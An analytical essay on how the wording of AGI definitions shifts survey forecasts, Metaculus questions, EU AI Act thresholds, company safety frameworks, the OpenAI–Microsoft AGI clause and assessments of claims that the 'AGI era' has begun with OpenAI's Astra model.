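A small change in a definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Laws and company rules are just as sensitive to wording, and many lawmakers and companies have avoided the term AGI and chosen something easier to check.

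### Six choices

Anyone who defines general AI by its capabilities has to make at least six choices. If they leave one out, readers will make it themselves.

| Choice | Easier to meet | Harder to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks count | A fixed list of tests | Anything people are paid to do |
| Comparison group | Typical adults | The best experts |
| Share of tasks | More than half | All |
| Physical work | Left out | Included |
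| Cost | Any cost | Cheaper than human workers |
| Human help | People may check and correct the work | None |

The share of tasks that a definition requires AI to do can change a forecast by decades. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about all the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median answer was that AI could feasibly automate 21.5 percent of them at the time, 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. Respondents gave an even chance of reaching 90 percent in 25 years and 99 percent in 50.

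Based on those answers, AI would be able to do "most" paid tasks between 2023 and 2028, 90 percent of them in 2043, and 99 percent in 2068. Raising the requirement from 90 to 99 percent doubles the wait, so a forecast about "nearly all tasks" that gives no percentage leaves the date uncertain by 25 years.

### Every task or every occupation

The clearest evidence comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, answered by 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The journal version adds that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts skewed the results.

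One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An older definition required only typical human performance in most professions. The other question was about "full automation of labor", which exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

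The two definitions agree on nearly every choice in the table. Both require machines to work unaided and to cost less than people, and neither leaves out physical work. Both exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so whether anyone would use the machines doesn't matter.

| | Every task | Every occupation |
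|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% date in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but in the 2023 forecast it comes 69 years later. In the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers also put full automation far later than high-level machine intelligence, with an even chance of it arriving within 122 years.

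To get these dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found the same gap in the raw answers. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for an event to reach a given probability, and the other half estimated the probability that it would happen within a given number of years. These are the median answers.

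| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

Forecasts also depend on whether researchers are asked for a year or a probability. Those asked when there would be an even chance of machines that can do every task typically said in 20 years, but those asked for the probability within 20 years put it at only 30 percent. In Grace and colleagues' combined figures, the even-chance date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. Nobody knows which form of the question produces better forecasts, so the survey gives them equal weight.

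### Why the answers differed

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what caused it, though they offer several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so some people asked the other question may have allowed for war or collapse. That could explain some of the gap, but researchers would have to expect a great deal of disruption for it to explain all 69 years.

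The survey provides some evidence against another possibility, that people who considered occupations mainly had physical work in mind. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were computer and mathematical jobs (91), followed by jobs in science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts and media (39). Most of these are done largely at a desk. Computer and mathematical jobs may have come first because AI researchers thought of their own profession.

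The order of the questions seems a more likely cause. The group that considered occupations first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to think of an especially difficult job. Picturing a surgeon at work brings specific obstacles to mind, while the abstract phrase "every task" is easy to accept without thinking of any. If this is right, the later date may come from more careful thought or from giving too much weight to one vivid example, and the survey cannot show which.

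Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when society would let machines take over. *AI impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a commentary on LessWrong, asks whether researchers really expect people to have AI that does everything better and then "sit on that for several generations". In their RAND report on AGI forecasts, Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, which the question told respondents to disregard. They also attach the older, weaker definition of high-level machine intelligence to the 2047 forecast. Researchers filling in a questionnaire probably confuse the wordings too, since even specialists writing a report do so.

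### Which date to quote

Adamczewski found that the earlier date, for tasks, has received far more publicity than the date for occupations. He proposes combining the two forecasts, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He is only moderately confident that combining them is an improvement. Part of the difference from the published dates also comes from his use of the median instead of the mean, a choice he has very little confidence in. Combining the forecasts makes sense if both questions describe the same event, but if respondents understood them as different events, the 2073 date doesn't forecast either one.

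A single date also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Many gave answers that imply a probability near zero of full automation by 2080 or 2100, and many others gave answers that imply a probability near 100 percent. The average for those years therefore mostly combines two opposing views, and few researchers' own estimates are close to it. Almost everyone surveyed would think a government was wrong to plan around 2116.

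Forecasts changed less when the questions were narrower. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks moved by an average of only one year. Steady forecasts can still be badly wrong. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to need 22 years before it could prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal, but AI systems have already solved open problems in mathematics. Because the question was narrow, the mistake was visible within three years. If a forecast of AGI were just as wrong, people could still defend it by choosing another definition of AGI.

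AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought".

### Two questions on Metaculus

Forecasting sites need precise definitions because someone eventually has to decide who was right. Metaculus, a site that scores its users on their predictions, has two long-running questions about general AI. Each requires one system to pass four tests.

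| | "Weakly general" AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
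| Technical skill | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Acting in a world | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a robot body |

The system must also be unified, not four separate programs sharing one interface. For example, it should be able to explain its answer to an exam question or describe what it sees in the game.

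According to Sarma and colleagues, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They consider the site's criteria a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. They expect its dates to be earlier than those from surveys because a forecasting site has to choose targets that someone can verify, and narrow targets are easier to reach.

That is true of the exam questions, but the opposite is true of the model car test. An AI that could do every remote job in the economy would fail the general question if no robot could fit the car's tiny parts. Since a system has to pass every test, the date depends on when one can pass the hardest. For the general question, that may well be the model car, the test least relevant to catastrophic risk.

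The weaker question has a different problem, which is that it could stay open long after AI had become far more capable than the question was meant to capture. It allows fewer than ten SAT papers in the system's training data, although developers now train models on a large part of the internet. It also refers to the Loebner contest, which no longer takes place. A company gains nothing by building a system to meet these conditions. Exact criteria prevent arguments about whether a system passed, but they also tie the forecast to what seemed difficult when the criteria were written.

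### "General-purpose AI" in European law

Policymakers are as sensitive to definitions as forecasters are. Sarma and colleagues describe 2024 wargames in which participants' recommendations varied widely depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, avoids the difficulty by regulating "general-purpose AI models". A model qualifies if it displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. This definition refers to capabilities but not to human performance, so it covers ordinary language models that few people would call AGI. Their developers must document how the models work and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties.

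"Significant" and "wide" are still matters of judgement, and a company needs to know whether the law applies before it releases a model. The European Commission therefore used training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, as a stand-in in its July 2025 guidelines. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video.

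A common estimate of training compute is 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on about 2 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version therefore took about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, just under the threshold, and the 13-billion-parameter version took about 1.6 × 10^23, just over it. Both can translate, summarise and chat about almost anything. The larger one does these things better, but it is hard to argue that only one of them is general.

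The Commission presents its compute figure as an indication, and unusual cases still depend on the wording of the Act. A model that only transcribes speech, for example, is not general-purpose, however much compute its training took. This is sensible, because most companies can get a quick answer from the figure, and the definition is there to correct wrong answers.

The Act has a second tier for models with "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model belongs in this tier if training took more than 10^25 operations, but the underlying test is whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. This test compares the model with other AI, which improves every year, so a model that could help someone build a weapon might stop being among the most advanced without becoming any less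 dangerous.

Sarma and colleagues call thresholds based on compute crude, though they see why officials like them, since they are easier to observe and administer than thresholds based on capabilities. The same amount of compute can produce very different abilities, companies can design models to stay just below the threshold, and compute figures are often secret. Better training methods also let developers get more capability from the same compute, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models over time.

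The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, also uses "general-purpose AI", which it defines as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The definition can be loose because it only has to identify the systems the report covers, and no penalty depends on it. This looseness has been useful because the field moves quickly. Capabilities advanced so much after the first edition came out in January 2025 that it needed two updates that year, but its subject did not have to change. The main danger is that readers will confuse "general-purpose AI", which already exists, with AGI.

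### Can a law ban an outcome?

The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban defines superintelligence by what the finished system could do. The legal objection to such a ban is that a court could establish that a system outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks only by testing it after it had been built. If the reason for the ban is that people might be unable to control such a system, punishing its maker at that point achieves little.

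The wording would also make the law hard for developers to follow. People should be able to tell in advance whether an act is illegal, but a company starting a training run does not know exactly what the model will be able to do. It could break the law by accident, or break it deliberately and convincingly claim it was an accident.

One reply is that the law often punishes attempts, so a company that announced a plan to build superintelligence would be easy to charge before it succeeded. This would stop open efforts and might cut off investment. But a company could describe the same work as building a better research assistant, and that description might be honest.

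A stronger reply is to keep the outcome as the purpose of the law and let regulators act on earlier signs. The Chemical Weapons Convention works roughly this way. It bans toxic chemicals that anyone intends to use as weapons, including ones nobody has invented yet, and also lists particular chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. A ban on superintelligence could similarly come with limits on training compute and a list of warning capabilities. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make governments reconsider their plans: AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. They do not propose these as legal limits, but a regulator could test for the first and demand records about the second.

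Lawmakers could also require developers to get a licence before training a model. A developer would have to show that the model was unlikely to cross the line, and uncertainty would count against the developer instead of the public. Regulators would block some harmless models, and they would block more if they acted on earlier warning signs. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad it would be to allow a dangerous model. The objection is therefore a good one against a ban that consists only of a definition and a penalty, but a government might still be able to enforce a ban that also set earlier limits.

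### Thresholds for particular dangers

Several leading AI companies have written safety frameworks that commit them to stronger precautions when a model reaches certain capabilities. Sarma and colleagues point out that the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use specific dangerous capabilities as triggers instead of general intelligence, because such capabilities may arrive before AGI. The table paraphrases one threshold of each kind from the 2025 versions of these frameworks.

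| Framework | Biological or chemical weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use such weapons | Fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |
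| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps groups with low or moderate resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Substantially speeds up AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 |

Separate thresholds for different capabilities let a company match its precautions to the danger, which a single threshold for AGI would not. If a model could help a novice make a weapon, the company needs filters that block that help and security that stops thieves from copying the model and removing the filters. A model that could automate AI research is dangerous even if no customer uses it, so filters on the public product would do little, and the company has to monitor what the model does inside its own laboratory.

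Automated AI research has its own threshold because many other dangers could follow from it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. The most common worries were that power would become concentrated and that progress would speed up out of public view.

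Thresholds for AI research involve some of the same choices as definitions of AGI. A model that doubled every engineer's output but could not plan a project by itself might well meet OpenAI's threshold. It would not meet Anthropic's, which requires the model to replace a person. Google DeepMind's is based on how much faster the whole field or company moves, which also depends on the computing power available for experiments. The three companies could therefore disagree about whether the same model had made AI research dangerous.

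The thresholds for weapons also involve a comparison group, because they concern how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The result therefore depends on whether the testers recruit biology students or members of the public, and on whether the control group may use a search engine. Such experiments are slow and seldom decisive. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it applied the stronger safeguards because it could not rule this out. That is a good way to handle a vague boundary when unneeded safeguards would inconvenience some users but missing ones could lead to a catastrophe.

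The companies write these thresholds themselves and revise them often. Anthropic's framework went from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 2.2 in May 2025. Some revision is necessary because early thresholds turn out to be untestable or to describe the wrong danger. But a company under pressure from competitors can also move a threshold that its next model is about to cross. Outsiders will find it hard to tell these changes apart unless the company publishes its reasons and its test results.

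## Can these definitions settle whether general AI has arrived?

Some definitions are exact enough to give a clear answer about a particular system, but different definitions lead to different answers, and the people who choose between them often have money at stake. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract under which the arrival of AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The companies changed how they would decide whether AGI had arrived, then removed the question from the contract in April 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI's president announced "the AGI era" without naming a test.

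### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's Charter publicly defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but Willison points out that a contract needs a more concrete definition.

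In 2023, the companies apparently agreed on a more concrete definition, which the technology news outlet The Information reported in December 2024. AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum owed to its earliest investors.

This is a strange definition of general AI, because a narrow product could meet it by selling extremely well, and a system that automated all of science could fail it if competitors drove down its price. It makes more sense as a contract term, because it stopped Microsoft from losing its rights before the technology was valuable enough to repay investors. The dollar figure made the test look more exact than it was. The test concerned the ability to generate profits, so somebody might have had to forecast what a new model would earn.

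At first OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration, which OpenAI could have used to end or change Microsoft's rights. Fortune also paraphrases OpenAI's definition as performing most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" at least as well as a human. That wording leaves out physical work and requires AI only to match people, so someone using it could declare AGI years earlier than someone using the Charter's definition.

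In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. They also changed what depended on it, as OpenAI (2025) set out:

- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
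- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

With the panel, neither company would judge its own case. But the announcement did not name the experts or give the definition they would apply. Courts often apply vague standards such as "reasonable care", but they have earlier cases to guide them, and this panel would have had no earlier cases to consult.

On 27 April 2026 the companies amended the contract again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied.

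Two companies with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake ended up preferring a date to a definition. The new terms are much easier to apply because nobody can dispute whether 2030 has arrived. The end of the clause doesn't prove that no definition could have worked, because the companies had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI, for example, also gained the freedom to sell all its products through other cloud providers.

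At about the same time, OpenAI published new principles. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that they gave AGI much less emphasis than the 2018 Charter had. The Charter was mainly about safety, long-term risks and the responsible development of AGI. The new principles treat AI more as a tool that is already changing society, and they discuss the concentration of power and how to share the economic gains. They may describe OpenAI's business more accurately. However, the Charter also promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI, and keeping that promise depends on someone recognising when AGI is near.

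### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Four days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major OpenAI partner, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

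As the AGI Society pointed out, neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Reporters supplied their own definitions. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) linked the claim to the Charter's definition, while *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) described AGI as AI equalling human capabilities. Brockman was also vague about which model had achieved it. *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”* (卜) reports that, in an interview recorded before the release, he thought it might be the previous model, Astra or the next one.

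Under the October 2025 contract, a declaration like this would have gone to the panel, and a positive verdict would have ended some of Microsoft's rights. By September 2026 it no longer affected the contract, so OpenAI had less reason to be careful with the term "AGI" and Microsoft had less reason to object. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term".

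The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age he would be very surprised if Astra could do everything an eight-year-old finds trivial. He is probably right, but failing at one such task would rule out AGI only under a definition that requires every human ability. Many definitions require only most tasks, or most paid work, and a system can meet those while still failing at some things children find easy.

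Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, does not think Astra has achieved AGI, but for a different reason: no definition or measurement is stable enough to support that judgement. This is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim as it stands, but it counts equally against a confident claim that AGI has not arrived, unless the person making it specifies what is missing.

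### Comparing Astra with proposed tests

The AGI Society tried to supply the missing evidence by checking Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These include Turing's imitation game; the Wozniak coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar home; and Nilsson's employment test, in which it must do jobs that people are paid to do. The Society found no generally accepted test for AGI, and nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the abilities the tests cover.

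Some of the evidence also came from other models. The Society relied on results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game. It also cites OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations that describe how fluids move, which OpenAI disclosed within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the solution, and Astra turned it into a form that a computer could check. The Society warns that abilities demonstrated across several systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them.

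This warning is right for a claim about Astra. It matters less for assessing what OpenAI could do, since OpenAI has both models and can use them together, so it makes sense to combine their results.

Brockman cited Astra's nearly perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but ARC Prize itself did not treat the score as proof of AGI. Walsh thinks the games measure one part of general intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to something new. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because AGI is meant to be general.

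### The Marcus–Brundage bet

One proposed standard uses ten tasks instead of a single test. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, describes a bet between Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, which both men agreed would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to the tasks again when he responded to Huang.

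| Standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

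A system that did all six of the easier tasks would still have to do two of the four hardest. Hardly anyone could do two of those four, so this is a much higher standard than matching a typical adult, or even a well-educated one. Someone could therefore lose the bet and still be right that AGI had arrived by a less demanding definition.

Converting proofs already looks achievable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new models converted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. "Nobel-quality" and "Oscar-quality" are much harder to define, so Marcus and Brundage left the decision to a panel of judges whom both sides accept. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide.

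Under the bet's rules, ten completely different programs would not count, but developers may adapt a system to a task at modest cost, for example with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This allowance is sensible because people need preparation too, such as seeing films before writing a great screenplay. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because they did not want the result to depend on advances in hardware.

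If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. At those odds, someone who cared only about the money would need to be about 91 percent sure of winning to take Brundage's side. He and Marcus disagree strongly about AI, but they agreed on what would count as evidence before they had it. OpenAI and Microsoft also agreed on a definition in advance, but each company stood to gain or lose far more depending on whether it was met.

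### Does AI outperform people at most paid work?

The Charter's definition is hard to apply to a whole economy, but researchers can test it on a sample of real jobs. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the job site Upwork. The projects include architectural plans, product designs, animations and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with what the professional delivered. The index is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

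| System | Share of projects | Number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the figures for Astra and Fable 5.2, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives those for Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. Astra, the model that prompted talk of an AGI era, could do about a fifth of the projects, which is hard to reconcile with "most". Fable 5.2 could do twice as many in November 2026, so a system may soon do more than half.

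Part of the increase since 2025 may come from better test conditions. The first agents had one hour and little of the software they needed, as Brand and Burnham (2026) explain in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. The Center for AI Safety later gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its work. So the early scores probably understated what the models could do.

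Even a score above 50 percent would not show that a system met the Charter's definition. The index counts ties as successes, whereas the Charter requires AI to outperform people. The index also counts every project equally, although some cost more than $10,000, so a system could complete most of the projects but earn much less than half the money. The sample is also small. If the projects were a random selection of remote work, a score of 52 percent would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

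The projects are not a random selection, however, and cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labour, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Brand and Burnham add that each project comes with all the information needed, while employees often have to find out what a client wants and adjust to feedback. They expect an AI with a high score to change how people work, with more delegating and checking, but not to replace whole jobs.

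Another test, OpenAI's GDPval, gives a very different result. It consists of 1,320 tasks, mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations. By February 2026, human experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to a professional's on 60 percent of tasks and rated the two equal on another 14 percent. Taken literally, this result means AI was already outperforming people at most of those tasks, seven months before Astra. The best score on the Remote Labor Index at the time was about 4 percent. Brand and Burnham attribute the difference to the longer projects in the index and to AI's weakness with images and sound.

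The judging is hard to automate. An AI judge used by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3 percent. For one project, a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture from an image generator that did not show the model. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch. A company that relied on an automatic judge could announce that AI had mastered most remote work long before clients agreed.

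The Center for AI Safety also found that projects that took people longer were not harder for AI. Models could not transcribe some music that a professional could write down quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some programming and digital art projects that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons depend on the assumption that models succeed less often as tasks get longer. That holds for much software work, but a definition of AGI based on task length would make little sense for these projects.

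### Already here, or still missing something

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI. Agüera y Arcas has since called language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. Musser notes that language is a separate faculty in people, and that someone with brain damage can lose it and still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models are different because their language and reasoning are not cleanly separated. The models can also call on other programs for tasks they do poorly.

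By Agüera y Arcas's definition, AGI arrived several years ago without causing a catastrophe or replacing most workers. He can accept that because he doesn't think generality implies high performance. But a safety researcher who adopted his definition would need another term for the systems that might be dangerous.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that current machines do not qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. He expects such a system to be more compact than a person, to have read far less, and to learn and reason much better. Bach's standard is close to Chollet's measure of learning efficiency. A system that fails Bach's standard can still be dangerous.

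Goertzel finds that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, and he thinks it lacks a creative spark. His first observation hardly counts against AGI, since a machine that could do everything one capable researcher can do would meet many human-level definitions. The missing spark might matter more, especially for PASTA, if it means people still have to supply the ideas. A tester could check this by seeing whether research slows down when people stop supplying them.

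### Is AGI a milestone?

In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a company's announcement of AGI would give nobody a reason to act. Abilities improve gradually, and businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology. A system's effects also depend on where and how people use it, so its importance may be clear only in retrospect. They contrast AGI with nuclear weapons, whose arrival was obvious. They also distinguish capability from power and think people can limit the power of very capable systems.

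The reaction to Astra partly supports them. Franzen thought Astra's ability to operate ordinary software mattered more immediately to businesses than the claim about AGI. A company could decide whether to use Astra for paperwork without an opinion on whether it was general AI.

A threshold can be useful even if nothing changes suddenly at that point. A voting age of 18 works well because age is easy to check, even though people don't suddenly become wise at 18. Safety frameworks similarly set thresholds for hacking or weapons capabilities so that stronger precautions are in place in time. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing against AGI as a single threshold, because AGI is hard to check and isn't closely tied to any one precaution. Their argument also relies on slow adoption, which would offer less protection if AI companies were the main users and automated their own research.

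### Should people stop using the term?

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that the term serves the people who sell AI. Alex Hanna is a sociologist, and Emily Bender is a linguist who co-wrote the paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots". They describe AGI as a vague promise of abundance that helps technology companies attract private and public money while avoiding accountability. They also think it distracts from social problems that governments could address now. They connect such promises to policies including Stargate, a huge American investment in AI infrastructure, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives had passed.

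The history of the Microsoft clause partly supports this argument, because the definition changed to suit a financial agreement. But a claim can be true even if it benefits the person making it. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as programs that are good only at predicting words. Systems trained to predict words now solve open mathematical problems and complete commissioned design work, so this part of their case looks much weaker than it did in 2025. Their advice to ask who benefits from a claim about AGI remains useful, especially when the claim comes without a test.

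In a 2025 paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues worry more about the term's effect on science. They argue that a shared word can make researchers believe they agree on a goal when they do not. It can also let them put off hard decisions about what a system is for, because a general system is supposed to be good for everything. They recommend more specific and more varied goals, and a larger role for people outside the field in choosing them.

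This is good advice for anyone planning research, but safety researchers have a different problem. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build general systems, whether or not the goal is well defined, and outsiders need some way to discuss what would happen if those companies succeeded. They can do so without the word "AGI" by naming particular capabilities, as Karnofsky did with PASTA.

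The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving responds to complaints about vagueness by arguing that a goal can be clear from afar and vague close up. A driver 200 miles from London knows which way to go and can tell London from Leeds. The directions are useful even if the driver, on reaching the edge of the city, may be unable to say which street is the first one in London. Similarly, "AGI" was a good enough name in 2002 to distinguish Goertzel's ambitions from a chess program, and it may have become less useful because AI is now much closer to the goal.

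Irving's point supports using the term for a distant aim. It is less useful to people writing contracts or laws, because they choose the wording while general AI is still distant and someone else has to apply it when general AI is close. In 2019, OpenAI and Microsoft could refer to "pre-AGI technologies" with little risk of an early dispute. By 2026 the exact boundary mattered, and they replaced it with a date.
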